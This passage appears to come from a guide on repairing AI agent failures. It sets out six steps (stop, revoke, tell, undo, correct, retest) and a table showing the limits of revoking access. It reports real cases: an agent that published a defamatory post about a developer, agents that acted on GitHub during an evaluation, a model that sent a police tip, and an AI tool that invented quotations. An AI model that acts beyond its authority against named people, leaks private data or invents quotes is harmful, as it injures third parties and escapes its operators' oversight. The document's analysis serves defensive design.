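The harm fell on Shambaugh, who spent hours writing a reply. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. This is his impression of scattered discussions, but it shows that the post persuaded some readers.

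The design lacked two layers, one requiring someone to approve a post about a named person before it appeared and one linking the post to someone who could correct it. The operator had put the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which may have protected his data but did not protect Shambaugh. He says he neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

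Activity records partly support his account. They show that the agent published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which Shambaugh considers good evidence that it was running by itself. They can't show whether its operator had told it in advance to hit back at critics.

### Six repair steps

Suppose Nora discovers that her agent has told Paul and Samir to meet at Northgate Cancer Centre. She and the designer should take these steps in order:

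1. Stop. Nora pauses the agent, including its scheduled jobs and any messages still waiting to go out. She keeps the log and handles anything urgent herself, such as a cancellation that someone is waiting for.
2. Revoke. She disconnects the accounts involved and cancels the standing permissions that allowed the message.
3. Tell those affected. She phones Lena and explains what the agent revealed, to whom and when.
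4. Undo. If Lena agrees, Nora asks Paul and Samir to delete the message and keep the information to themselves, and suggests another meeting place.
5. Correct the rule. The designer adds the missing check for details taken from another conversation.
6. Retest. The designer repeats the failed request, varies the names, places and wording, and runs the earlier tests again to see whether the new check causes needless questions. Nora reconnects the agent only after that.

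AISI took most of these steps. It ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and disabled internal access to its most capable models. It told GitHub, where the agents had acted, and worked with it to notify users and remove what the agents had left behind. AISI is now adding network controls and live monitoring, and checking past evaluations for similar behaviour.

Telling the affected people comes before undoing the agent's actions because they may not want the remedy the operator would choose. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down but asked GitHub to keep its account visible as a public record. If the operator had deleted everything, he would have destroyed evidence that Shambaugh wanted preserved.

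The call to Lena also shouldn't wait until Nora knows why the failure happened. Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Better monitoring could have shortened the 72 days, but the next nine depended on how quickly Anthropic passed on what it already knew. A designer should record these two periods separately.

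Correcting the rule means changing what the agent can do. MJ Rathbun's operator says that when the agent reported negative feedback, he told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared. According to Engadget, Anthropic made firmer changes by dropping some tests on public websites, moving others offline and heavily restricting some of the tools its models use to reach the internet.

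Designers can also use a new rule to find old failures. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing transcripts of past evaluations. A designer can run the corrected check over Nora's logs to find other messages that should have been held. Each of these messages may have affected another person who should be told.

### Why revoking access doesn't recall data

Cancelling an access token blocks the agent's next request, but the email service has no control over copies that have already left.

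| Where the information is now | What revoking does | What else Nora can do |
|---|---|---|
| Her mailbox | Stops further reading through that connection | Check that the agent has no other route, such as notifications |
| The agent's memory and notes | Nothing | Delete them, including conclusions the agent drew |
| The provider's logs and backups | Nothing | Ask for deletion, once nobody needs them as evidence |
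| Paul's inbox | Nothing | Ask him to delete the message, without being able to check |
| Copies that Paul or his own agent passed on | Nothing | Ask Paul who received them, and contact those people |

When data is deleted, it is easy to overlook the conclusions the agent has drawn from it. If the agent has inferred that Lena may be pregnant and saved the note "no wine bars with Lena", deleting Lena's emails leaves the note in place, and the agent could keep acting on it after Nora has disconnected her mailbox. Software that records which messages a note came from can delete the note along with them, but deletion can't make Paul forget what he has already read.

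Published information is even harder to correct. The technology site Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. Shutting down MJ Rathbun could not have removed the quotations, because a different system had produced them and they had reached readers separately. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the error, but Shambaugh asked it to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong. Some readers had taken the retraction to mean that the attack itself was in doubt.
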